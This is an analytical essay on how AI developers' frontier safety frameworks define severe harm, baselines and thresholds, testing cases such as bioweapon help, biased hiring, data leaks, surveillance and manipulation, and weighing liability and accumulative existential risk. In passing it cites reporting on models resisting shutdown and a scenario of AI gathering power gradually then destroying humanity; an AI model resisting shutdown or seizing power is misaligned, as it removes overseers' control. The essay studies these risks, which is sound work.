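Whether a model increases a risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a would-be weapon maker with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those from 2023. Meta and Microsoft use baselines that change as new tools become available. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta looks for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not already produce, and Microsoft takes account of models whose weights anyone can download.

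Suppose a new model can help a beginner grow a dangerous pathogen, and a rival's free model already gives the same help. The new model is dangerous compared with what was available in 2021, but it adds almost nothing to what is available today. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases, none large enough to count by itself, add up to a large one. But a fixed baseline may hold back careful developers while others go ahead, and it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI.

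OpenAI's fixed date keeps a danger in scope when competitors catch up, but the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the competitor.

Any test of novelty makes most of the harms on NIST's list harder to include, whichever baseline year a company chooses, because people discriminated, invaded privacy and made mistakes long before 2021. A model that does these things counts as a new danger only if it does them on a new scale or much more cheaply.

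### How much harm is severe?

OpenAI and Anthropic set the bar for severity in very different ways, and each has used more than one definition.

| Document | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident |
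| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
| Anthropic's current policy (2026) | No number | No number |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework requires 40 times as many victims for a harm to be severe as its legal one, the Frontier Governance Framework, although grave injuries also count toward the total. An attack that killed 300 people would be severe under the Frontier Governance Framework but not under the Preparedness Framework, unless it also injured many more or did enormous economic damage.

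This is a little surprising, since OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because they have different purposes. It says it uses the higher bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

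Anthropic's first policy defined catastrophic risks using numerical thresholds, which the company later dropped. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, quotes the definition, which covered large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without the model. Kasirzadeh objected that Anthropic had not justified its figures, asking why the threshold was thousands of deaths and not 100,000, and who has the authority to decide. A developer might argue for a higher threshold simply to put its own model in a lower risk class.

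Anthropic's plain-meaning definition covers harms such as the destabilization of global systems, which allows it to include disasters that are hard to count in deaths or dollars. Elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic worries about research that could rapidly upset the global balance of power. The policy also gives one concrete comparison for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the company has in mind events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

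But removing the numbers doesn't resolve Kasirzadeh's objection, because someone at Anthropic still has to decide how much harm is enough to include a risk in the framework. It also makes that decision harder for outsiders to check, since even an arbitrary number lets them notice when a company ignores it.

### Four harms put to the test

The table applies the Forum's four features to four harms, using OpenAI's definitions where the Forum is vague. Some of the answers are debatable.

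| Harm | Worse than existing tools? | Severe enough? | Credible path? | Sudden or irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes, if it enables beginners | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biased hiring software | Perhaps, because of its scale | Not by OpenAI's own framework | Yes | Probably not |
| Leak of personal data | Usually not | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Mass surveillance | Yes, because it becomes cheap | Unclear | Yes | Possibly irreversible |

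#### Help with a biological weapon

Biological weapons fit the criteria best. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help that the tools of 2021 could not. It can measure this reasonably well, with tests that cover five stages of making and using a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. OpenAI estimates that a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions of people. Developers also cannot recall a contagious disease once it has spread.

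#### Biased hiring software

Hiring software is a harder case. Suppose many employers screen applicants with software built on the same model, and 8 million people from one disadvantaged group apply through it in a year. Suppose also that bias in the model lowers each applicant's chance of an offer by half a percentage point. No applicant would notice so small a difference, but it adds up to 40,000 lost offers. If each lost offer costs the applicant $30,000, the total loss is $1.2 billion a year.

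That is more than the $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but it doesn't fit the rest of the wording, which refers to "property damages or losses arising from a single incident". A job offer isn't property in the ordinary sense, although someone might argue that lost wages count as "losses".

The requirement of a single incident is the greater obstacle. The damage comes from thousands of separate hiring decisions by different employers over a year, and nobody could say which rejected applicants would otherwise have received offers. By contrast, a fire that destroyed $1.2 billion of warehouses in an afternoon would easily meet the description.

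OpenAI gives these figures as examples, so it could still call the total severe, but its Preparedness Framework gives it less discretion. At $1.2 billion a year, the biased software would take more than 160 years to cause $200 billion of damage. To cause that much in one year, it would have to lower each applicant's chance of an offer by 83 percentage points, and few applicants have a chance that high to begin with.

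The $1.2 billion may not count as economic damage. If the 40,000 jobs went to other applicants, the economy as a whole might lose very little. The result is unfair because of who loses, which a threshold based on total damage doesn't measure.

Kasirzadeh also criticized Anthropic's first policy for judging models one at a time, because several models that each stay below a threshold might exceed it together. The hiring example would have the same problem if four developers each supplied the software for 2 million of the applicants, since each model would account for only $300 million.

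Biased hiring meets some of the other criteria better than the disasters do. The path from the model to the harm is short and plausible. The harm is also fairly simple to measure, because testers can give the model pairs of résumés that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and compare the scores. Discrimination is old, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not produce it on the same scale, and discrimination by one biased model at thousands of employers might qualify.

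It is less clear whether biased hiring meets the speed criterion. Each rejected applicant feels the loss immediately, but the total harm becomes large only over months, and an employer who discovers the bias can stop using the software and reconsider the applications. Biased hiring fails the severity criterion and probably the speed criterion too, and under OpenAI's rule failing one criterion is enough to exclude a risk.

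#### A leak of personal data

A data leak meets the criteria that biased hiring has the most trouble meeting, because it happens suddenly, can't be undone once strangers have read the data, and is clearly a single incident. If hackers published the chatbot conversations of 100 million people and each person lost $15 as a result, the total loss would be $1.5 billion. That could meet the figure in the Frontier Governance Framework if financial losses count, but it would be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework.

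Database theft is also hard to count as a new risk, because it was happening long before chatbots existed. The developer's model may also play no part in the theft, whereas OpenAI's numerical examples concern harm to which a model would "materially contribute". OpenAI could treat the theft as a cyberattack if hackers used the model to break into the database and the attack was large and sophisticated enough. If an employee left the database open to the public, it would be an ordinary security failure, though the people whose conversations appeared online would lose the same privacy.

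#### Mass surveillance

Suppose a government uses a model to read every message its citizens send and list those who criticize it. Security services have long intercepted messages but never had enough staff to read them all. This change fits OpenAI's novelty criterion, which includes outcomes that existing tools can't produce for the same cost. The path to harm is credible, and the harm might be irreversible in practice if the government used its lists to arrest everyone who could have organized against it.

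Severity is much harder to establish. A death count doesn't include people who are afraid to speak freely, and it would be strange to put a dollar value on their silence. Anthropic's plain-meaning definition could more easily include such a harm, but destabilizing global systems seems to require more than the loss of privacy in one country.

The risk from surveillance is also hard to measure, because surveillance depends largely on ordinary reading ability, the same skill a company uses to sort customer complaints. A reading test would therefore be a poor measure of the danger, and a developer could hardly set a threshold without including almost every useful model.

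### Manipulation

Manipulation is a borderline case, and three leading developers have treated it differently. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said the framework covered risks that met its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its support for state laws on recording where AI-generated content comes from.

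Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework as a whole divided safety and security experts. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Its explanation suggests that the harm was not severe enough, but a campaign that overturned a national election could plausibly do enormous damage. It would be easier to argue that the harm is hard to measure or too slow, since people usually change their minds gradually and for many reasons.

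The argument for leaving out risks that need help from society is weaker. OpenAI still tracks biological weapons, even though it says it will contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reaches its Critical threshold for biology.

Five months later, the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and its scope depends heavily on which contexts Google identifies as high-stakes.

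Google added manipulation to its framework mostly because it had research to build on, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests involving human participants. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described how such a study works. Researchers record participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assign them to one of three conditions. One condition has no AI. In the other two, a model tries to steer participants, with explicit instructions to do so in only one of them. Afterward, the researchers measure attitudes again, observe what participants do, and explain the experiment to them.

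The researchers look at efficacy, which is whether the manipulation works, and propensity, which is how readily the model attempts it. The distinction is useful because a model that often tries to manipulate people may fail, while one that rarely tries may succeed when told to do it.

These studies suggest that developers can measure at least some manipulation before releasing a model. They don't show how well attitude changes in an experiment predict what would happen in an election, when voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. Google calls its capability level for manipulation "exploratory".

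According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic recognized in its May 2025 policy that highly persuasive models could be a risk but, after consulting experts, left persuasion out of its commitments because it was "not yet sufficiently understood." The current version has no threshold for persuasion either. Google seems to have responded to similar uncertainty in the opposite way, by adopting a tentative capability level to learn more.

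OpenAI had a legal reason to bring manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, because the EU's code of practice requires signatories to consider it in every case. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", as Google does, and explains that the field is new.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring over pre-release testing is reasonable for influence campaigns, which leave traces such as networks of fake accounts. But the company's two documents now differ on whether manipulation belongs among the gravest risks, and neither states how manipulative a model must be before OpenAI has to act. If tests showed that a new model could reliably change how people vote, Google would have a capability level to compare it with. OpenAI would have a risk category but no threshold, and Anthropic would have neither in its Responsible Scaling Policy, although it deals with additional legal requirements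 in separate documents.

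## Do the differences between these harms justify separate treatment?

A company has good reason to leave fairness and privacy out of its frontier framework if these harms need different methods from catastrophes and somebody manages them elsewhere. A town can sensibly treat heart attacks in an emergency room and diabetes in a clinic, because heart attacks need a doctor within minutes and diabetes needs years of checkups. But if the town has no clinic, the difference between the diseases doesn't justify leaving diabetes untreated.

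The case for managing these harms with different methods is fairly strong, because developers have to act earlier against catastrophes and can learn little about discrimination from tests of dangerous abilities. But most of the arguments show only that a developer should handle bias and privacy differently, not that it can do without firm commitments on them. Whether anyone manages the omitted harms is a separate question, which depends on what companies and governments do.

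### Correcting harm afterward

A developer that finds bias in a model can retrain it, test it again and release a better version, but nobody can undo an epidemic this way. People have made most technologies safe by trial and error, which works only if they survive the errors. The Frontier Model Forum relies on this difference when it argues that frontier risks need prevention. It points out that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors already separate manageable risks from those that call for exceptional precautions.

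In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, recommends choosing a response according to how urgent a risk is and how far its consequences could reach.

| Risk | Recommended response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with local effects | Rapid action to stop the spread | Fake nude pictures of a colleague |
| Gradual, with widespread effects | Long-term monitoring and timely adjustment | Bias in software used by thousands of employers |
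| Urgent, widespread and hard to reverse | Tests and thresholds before release, with a way to shut the system down | Help with a biological weapon |
| Less urgent, local and easy to correct | Routine management and periodic review | A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours |

This supports treating the harms differently, but it doesn't divide them by subject. According to the conference, risks of the same general kind may need different responses, and a large expansion in use should prompt a new assessment. A biased résumé sorter might need only a yearly review at one small firm but would need continuous monitoring if thousands of firms used it.

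A small harm may also be as permanent as a large one for the person affected. Correcting a system that sorts job applicants helps next year's applicants, but it doesn't give last year's applicants the jobs they lost or the experience they would have gained. Similarly, fixing a system that leaked psychiatric records doesn't restore the patients' privacy.

A society can survive a leaked record, find out how it happened and protect the next one, but it may not get a second chance after a large enough disaster. This difference, rather than irreversibility alone, separates catastrophes from the other harms on NIST's list. It justifies demanding much more certainty before releasing a model that might help start an epidemic.

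The differences between these harms don't justify waiting for complaints about bias. Drug companies test for side effects before they sell a drug, even though each side effect harms one patient at a time and the company can withdraw the drug later. If bias is as easy to measure as defenders of separate treatment suggest, a developer can measure it before release.

### The model and its uses

If a model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, so can every product built on it, and anyone who steals the weights gets that capability too. The developer is therefore the natural party to test for it and restrict it. Fairness depends much more on how the model is used. A hospital hiring nurses and a warehouse hiring forklift drivers need different qualifications, draw different applicants and may be subject to different laws. The employer knows these details, but the model's developer usually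 doesn't.

But a flaw in one model can also reach every product built on it. The World Internet Conference cites a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that a few suppliers provide most of the specialized chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. If many banks depend on the same supplier, a single failure could disrupt them all at once. The board was concerned with interruptions in service, but a bias in a shared model would also spread to every bank that uses it. Bias would be harder to notice than an interruption, because a bank may not know that its model has started to rate some customers lower.

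Deployers are also badly placed to fix such a flaw. If 5,000 employers each spent $20,000 testing the same model for bias, they would spend $100 million in total looking for one defect, and few of them could remove it from the weights. The developer could test once and retrain the model for everybody.

The line between developer and deployer is also not very clear. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that some companies fill several roles at once, and others adapt an existing model for a new sector. They found no standard way to list what a finished product depends on or who is responsible where its parts meet. An employer might buy a sorter from a software firm that has fine-tuned (trained further) a model from a third company. If the sorter marks women down, each of the three can plausibly blame the others.

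The harm from a dangerous ability also depends on how it is used. Instructions for growing a virus do little damage without a laboratory and someone who wants to hurt people. Ziosi and colleagues criticize capability thresholds partly because the thresholds measure what a model could make possible and often neglect outside conditions, such as how many attackers there are and what they can do.

So the difference is one of degree. The World Internet Conference suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control, information and ability to respond, which seems sensible. Under that division, a developer would test for general tendencies, such as scoring a résumé lower when it has a woman's name, much as a tire manufacturer tests whether its tires burst without knowing where customers will drive. The employer would check the finished résumé sorter on its own applicants.

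### Could fairness have a threshold?

Capability thresholds work best for abilities that models gain as they improve, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The World Internet Conference, citing OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, reports that frontier models could not yet carry out an entire attack on a well-defended target without help. By the beginning of September, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A rule requiring stronger safeguards at that threshold could therefore be tied to a definite change in what models could do.

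A model can discriminate at any level of ability. A weak model can score women lower because of patterns in its training data, and a much stronger one may or may not do the same. A developer therefore couldn't use a threshold based on general ability to determine whether a model discriminates. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, and they give risks to fundamental rights as an example.

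This is probably the best argument for separate methods, but it rules out only one type of threshold. Older industries often put the limit on the harm itself, however capable the technology is. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

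A developer could set a similar limit for bias. It could have its model score matched pairs of résumés and delay release if the average scores for men and women differed by more than a stated amount. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination, deception and economic harm, according to Ziosi and colleagues, while others warn that such harms are hard to express in risk-management terms.

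Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required license. A system that picks everyone with a license selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. One that picks 40 of each must reject ten licensed men and accept ten women without a license. A developer that sets a threshold must therefore choose between selecting by license and selecting men and women at equal rates, and the right choice may depend on why fewer of the women have licenses.

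The Frontier Model Forum also says that most governments recognize the risks in frontier frameworks and that international law already covers some of them, whereas culture may affect how people see other AI risks. For example, almost everyone wants to prevent a smallpox attack, but people disagree much more about whether a bank should correct its scores for past discrimination. Broad agreement makes catastrophic risks easier to handle with methods from safety engineering, such as fixed thresholds and tests of whether safeguards work.

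This argument has some merit, but developers have set thresholds for catastrophe without agreeing on what counts as one. OpenAI alone has used both 50 deaths and thousands of deaths as its standard for severe harm. A company could likewise choose an imperfect measure of bias, publish it and explain the choice. People would object, and the company could revise the measure, as it already revises its other thresholds.

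### A short list and what it leaves out

A team that tries to monitor every risk may miss the most serious one. The Frontier Model Forum argues that ranking risks by severity lets a company allocate its resources in proportion to that severity. Some people go further and say that AI safety should deal only with catastrophes because the stakes are highest. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) calls this a popular argument and rejects it.

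A one in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, more than almost any biased product could cause. But nobody knows whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million, and at one in a million the expected number falls to ten. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* similarly objects that people's judgments of long-term catastrophic risk can be biased and poorly supported. Even so, a small chance of losing millions of people deserves a dedicated team, though that doesn't mean the same company should have no team for other harms.

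Experts don't agree on what a short list should contain, either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if everyone had picked at random. The next most common choices were the centralization of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and two risks tied at 21.6%, dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality.

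These answers partly support the developers. Frontier frameworks are meant to address weapons and dangerous capabilities, and neither discrimination nor privacy made the top five. But the concentration of power and the loss of a shared reality did make the top five, and the frameworks cover them only partly, through provisions on manipulation.

Another objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that examines the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

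Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and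 how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Worry about immediate harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller increase could easily have been chance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

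In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same statistical adjustment, this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051, with the usual cutoff at 0.05). The larger third experiment found no such effect. Overall, the evidence is against distraction among the public but doesn't quite rule it out.

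The experiments are much weaker evidence about companies. A reader can worry about both epidemics and biased software, but an engineer can't use the same hours to test for both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Finding out whether frontier frameworks divert resources would require comparing companies' spending and staffing before and after they adopted one.

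In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues (2025) break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and they doubt most of its steps. For example, critics say such talk feeds hype and investment, but ChatGPT's success may have attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed may have raised fears of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept, however, that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms. This matters because frontier frameworks began as self-regulation. A legislator who hears that a company already has a detailed safety framework may not notice that it doesn't mention discrimination.

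### What lawsuits can deter

In principle, the threat of lawsuits can make companies careful without special rules. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Catastrophes are an exception because the harm can exceed what a company is able to pay. Economists call a company that can't pay in full "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the care people take.

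Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but victims can't collect more than the $50 billion the company has, so the company's expected loss is only $500 million a year. If a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would remove the danger, it would save society five times its cost, but the company would lose money by paying for it.

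The same company would have enough financial reason to prevent a smaller harm. If the possible harm were $5 billion, the company could pay all of it, and a 1% annual chance would cost it $50 million a year on average. It would therefore spend $40 million to remove the risk. In general, it makes financial sense for the company to spend up to the probability of the harm multiplied by the cost of the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller.

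Shavell (2005) makes the same distinction in a later model. People who can pay for any harm they might cause take the right amount of care, and engage in a risky activity only when its benefits exceed the expected harm. If they can't pay, they engage in it too often. The model concerns individuals, but Shavell says many of its conclusions should also apply to firms. One possible remedy is to require people to hold enough assets or insurance, though it is hard to imagine an insurer covering $500 billion. For harm on that scale, rules that apply before anything goes wrong, such as a duty to test and secure models, are more practical.

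A larger company would have the same problem if the disaster were larger. If courts valued each life at $10 million, an epidemic that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion in harm.

This is a strong argument for special rules on catastrophe, but people who cause smaller harms can also escape liability, because their victims may never sue. Such a "disappearing defendant" may have plenty of money but never face the victims in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, compare this problem with that of injurers who can't pay in full, and question whether the two affect accident prevention in the same way.

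People harmed by biased software often don't know it. A rejected job applicant, for example, sees only her own result. If the software lowered women's chance of an offer from 5% to 4.5%, a researcher would need data on about 28,000 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single employer might have a few hundred. The developer could learn more by testing the model on matched résumés, but the applicant has no access to the model and may not know which one the employer uses.

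Even someone who suspected the cause would find it hard to prove. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains that gradual harms are difficult to see because no single event draws attention, many causes act together, and researchers must decide what to measure and for how long. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, for instance, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or the person may have already been lonely and turned to it for company.

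Employment statistics raise the same problem on a larger scale. Bank of Korea research cited by the World Internet Conference found that employment among Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with industries highly exposed to AI accounting for 268,000 of the lost jobs. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring, and a young person without a job would struggle to prove in court that AI was the cause.

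The table compares the catastrophe above with the earlier example of hiring software that denies a disadvantaged group 40,000 job offers, worth $30,000 each. The calculations use an assumed rate of one victim in 1,000 suing successfully, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

| | Catastrophe | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $500 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Successful claims | As many as the company can pay | 40 of 40,000 |
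| Total paid | $50 billion | $1.2 million |
| Share of the harm paid | 10% | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, lawsuits deter biased software far less than they deter the catastrophe. Even if the guess of one in 1,000 is too low, the developer of the biased software pays for a smaller share of the harm than the developer that causes the catastrophe, as long as the software's victims recover less than a tenth of their losses.

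The remedies differ, however. A court could in theory make up for the missing lawsuits by multiplying the damages in the few that succeed, but that would mean awarding $30 million for one lost job. Group lawsuits, or a regulator with the power to inspect hiring software, would be more realistic. None of these would do much about the catastrophe, because the company would already have lost everything it had. Rules have to prevent catastrophes before they happen, whereas the main problem with biased software is detecting it. This difference supports separate methods, but it also undermines the idea that courts can handle whatever the frontier frameworks leave out.

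### Small harms that add up

All the arguments so far treat bias, surveillance and the loss of trust as lesser harms than catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that they could help cause one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent decline of humanity. In the usual account, which Kasirzadeh calls the *decisive* hypothesis, such an outcome follows a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine taking control. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

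Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disruption starts in one part, spreads to connected parts, and grows as each failure adds strain to the rest. Past a certain point, a small additional shock can change the whole system. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and AI profiling treats some groups unfairly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and people no longer trust one another or their governments enough to cooperate. Regional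 conflicts grow into larger wars.

If Kasirzadeh is right, a framework meant to prevent catastrophes leaves out some of their causes when it ignores surveillance and discrimination. She calls the wider problem "risk fragmentation", in which separate approaches to social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed.

The scenario is less damaging to frontier frameworks than it first appears, however, because the collapse starts with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, one of the dangers OpenAI and Google already try to prevent. Stopping the attack would have prevented this collapse, though a society so fragile might have collapsed for some other reason. Discrimination also plays a fairly small part in the scenario. It deepens existing inequalities, but it is hard to say whether the collapse would have happened without it. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim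 that every social risk could become existential.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic only partly supports her argument, because it showed both that a shock can spread fast and that societies can take a very large one without collapsing.

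The other objection is that the theory is too complicated to be useful, since nobody can track thousands of small disruptions and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it reflects how the world works. She wants better monitoring and computer simulations, and acknowledges that researchers still need ways to tell when disruptions have become critical. Until researchers have those, a company could not easily turn her theory into a rule for delaying a model.

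Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in such scenarios don't fight back. He argues that feedback in Kasirzadeh's account only makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, organize and change course. This criticism is serious but slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance. In the scenario, their resistance only leads their governments to watch them more closely, but it could just as well bring down the government or produce a privacy law. Jedlička still expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

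Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue more modestly that the harms of today's AI could make other existential risks worse. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require predicting the collapse of civilization. If deepfakes led people to ignore official warnings, for example, an epidemic would kill more of them, whether or not AI had helped to start it.

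The accumulative argument is also stronger for catastrophe than for extinction. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until it was close to failing. The 2008 crisis did not threaten human survival, but it cost far more than the hundreds of billions of dollars that count as severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

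Vredenburgh also explains why caution tends to fail in such cases. A rule against actions with a serious chance of great harm may never apply if people consider each action separately, because each new AI system adds little to the danger and may bring real benefits. Considered together, the same decisions might well call for caution. She adds that decisive risks can build up this way too, as each slightly more advanced model adds a little to the chance of disaster. This is the "risk creep" that can follow when developers measure marginal risk against a moving baseline.

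In their reply to her, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a slow cause can have a sudden result, since AI systems might gather power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once. How suddenly a harm strikes is therefore a poor guide to how early anyone could have foreseen it.

The two kinds of risk may still need different methods. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it and plans for emergencies. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. Vredenburgh suggests learning from the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock, although nobody has yet worked out how to test a society's resilience to AI in this way.

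A single developer could not run such a test alone. It can check whether its model writes convincing propaganda, but it can't measure how many people have stopped believing the news after years of using chatbots from several companies. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is safe for long-term use just because a sample of its answers looked acceptable. Testing long-term safety would require following users over time and comparing them with similar people who used AI less. Developers could help by giving researchers access to usage data, with protections for users' privacy. A company could commit to this in its frontier framework without setting a capability threshold.

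## Do developers manage the missing characteristics through other policies?

Developers manage the missing characteristics only partly through other policies. Outside their frontier frameworks, they have rules about discrimination, privacy and disclosure, some of them strict. But most of these rules limit what customers may do with a model. Few require the developer to find out whether the model itself is biased, and even fewer would delay its release if it were.

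Anthropic defends the narrow scope of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the policy itself, writing that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important and that its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts "address other concerns". The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar claim about many developers but does not name the policies.

These policies can fairly be judged by the same criteria as the frontier frameworks: whether the company sets a measurable limit, makes a particular person responsible, lets outsiders check the work, and will delay a release if the model fails.

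### Rules for customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses Claude, including companies that build software on it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, gives the current version's effective date as 12 November 2026.

Anthropic forbids users to discriminate on the basis of attributes such as race, gender, caste or disability. They may not collect health data or other private information without permission, make fake sexual images of people who have not consented, or track someone's movements, messages or associations without consent. These bans cover much of what the frontier frameworks leave out. It is less clear whether they would stop the supermarket app that infers a customer is pregnant, since she gave the store her shopping data herself.

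Anthropic has stricter rules for using its models in decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, which cover 11 areas including employment, housing, credit, insurance and public benefits. Before a user acts on the model's recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it. The user must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the decision. Some wholly favorable decisions don't need the review, so an insurer may pay a claim without it but needs it to refuse one.

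Suppose the landlord's screening software ran on Claude. Anthropic would require someone with suitable training or experience to check the prospective tenant's application before the landlord rejected her, and that person would remain responsible for the decision. The landlord would also have to tell her that AI was involved. These requirements would give her some of what NIST calls transparency and accountability, but the landlord wouldn't have to tell her which model was used, explain her low score, or offer her an appeal.

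That is still more than she gets from any of the three leading frontier frameworks. It may also be more than she would have had before. Anthropic previously described its high-risk requirements as rules for consumer-facing uses, so an employer could have argued that they didn't apply to a résumé sorter that only its staff could see.

Human review catches large errors better than small biases. A reviewer might notice that the software had confused a tenant with someone else. But if a résumé sorter lowered each woman's chance of an offer by half a percentage point, an employer with 200 female applicants would on average make one fewer offer to women, and nobody reading the applications one at a time could notice the difference.

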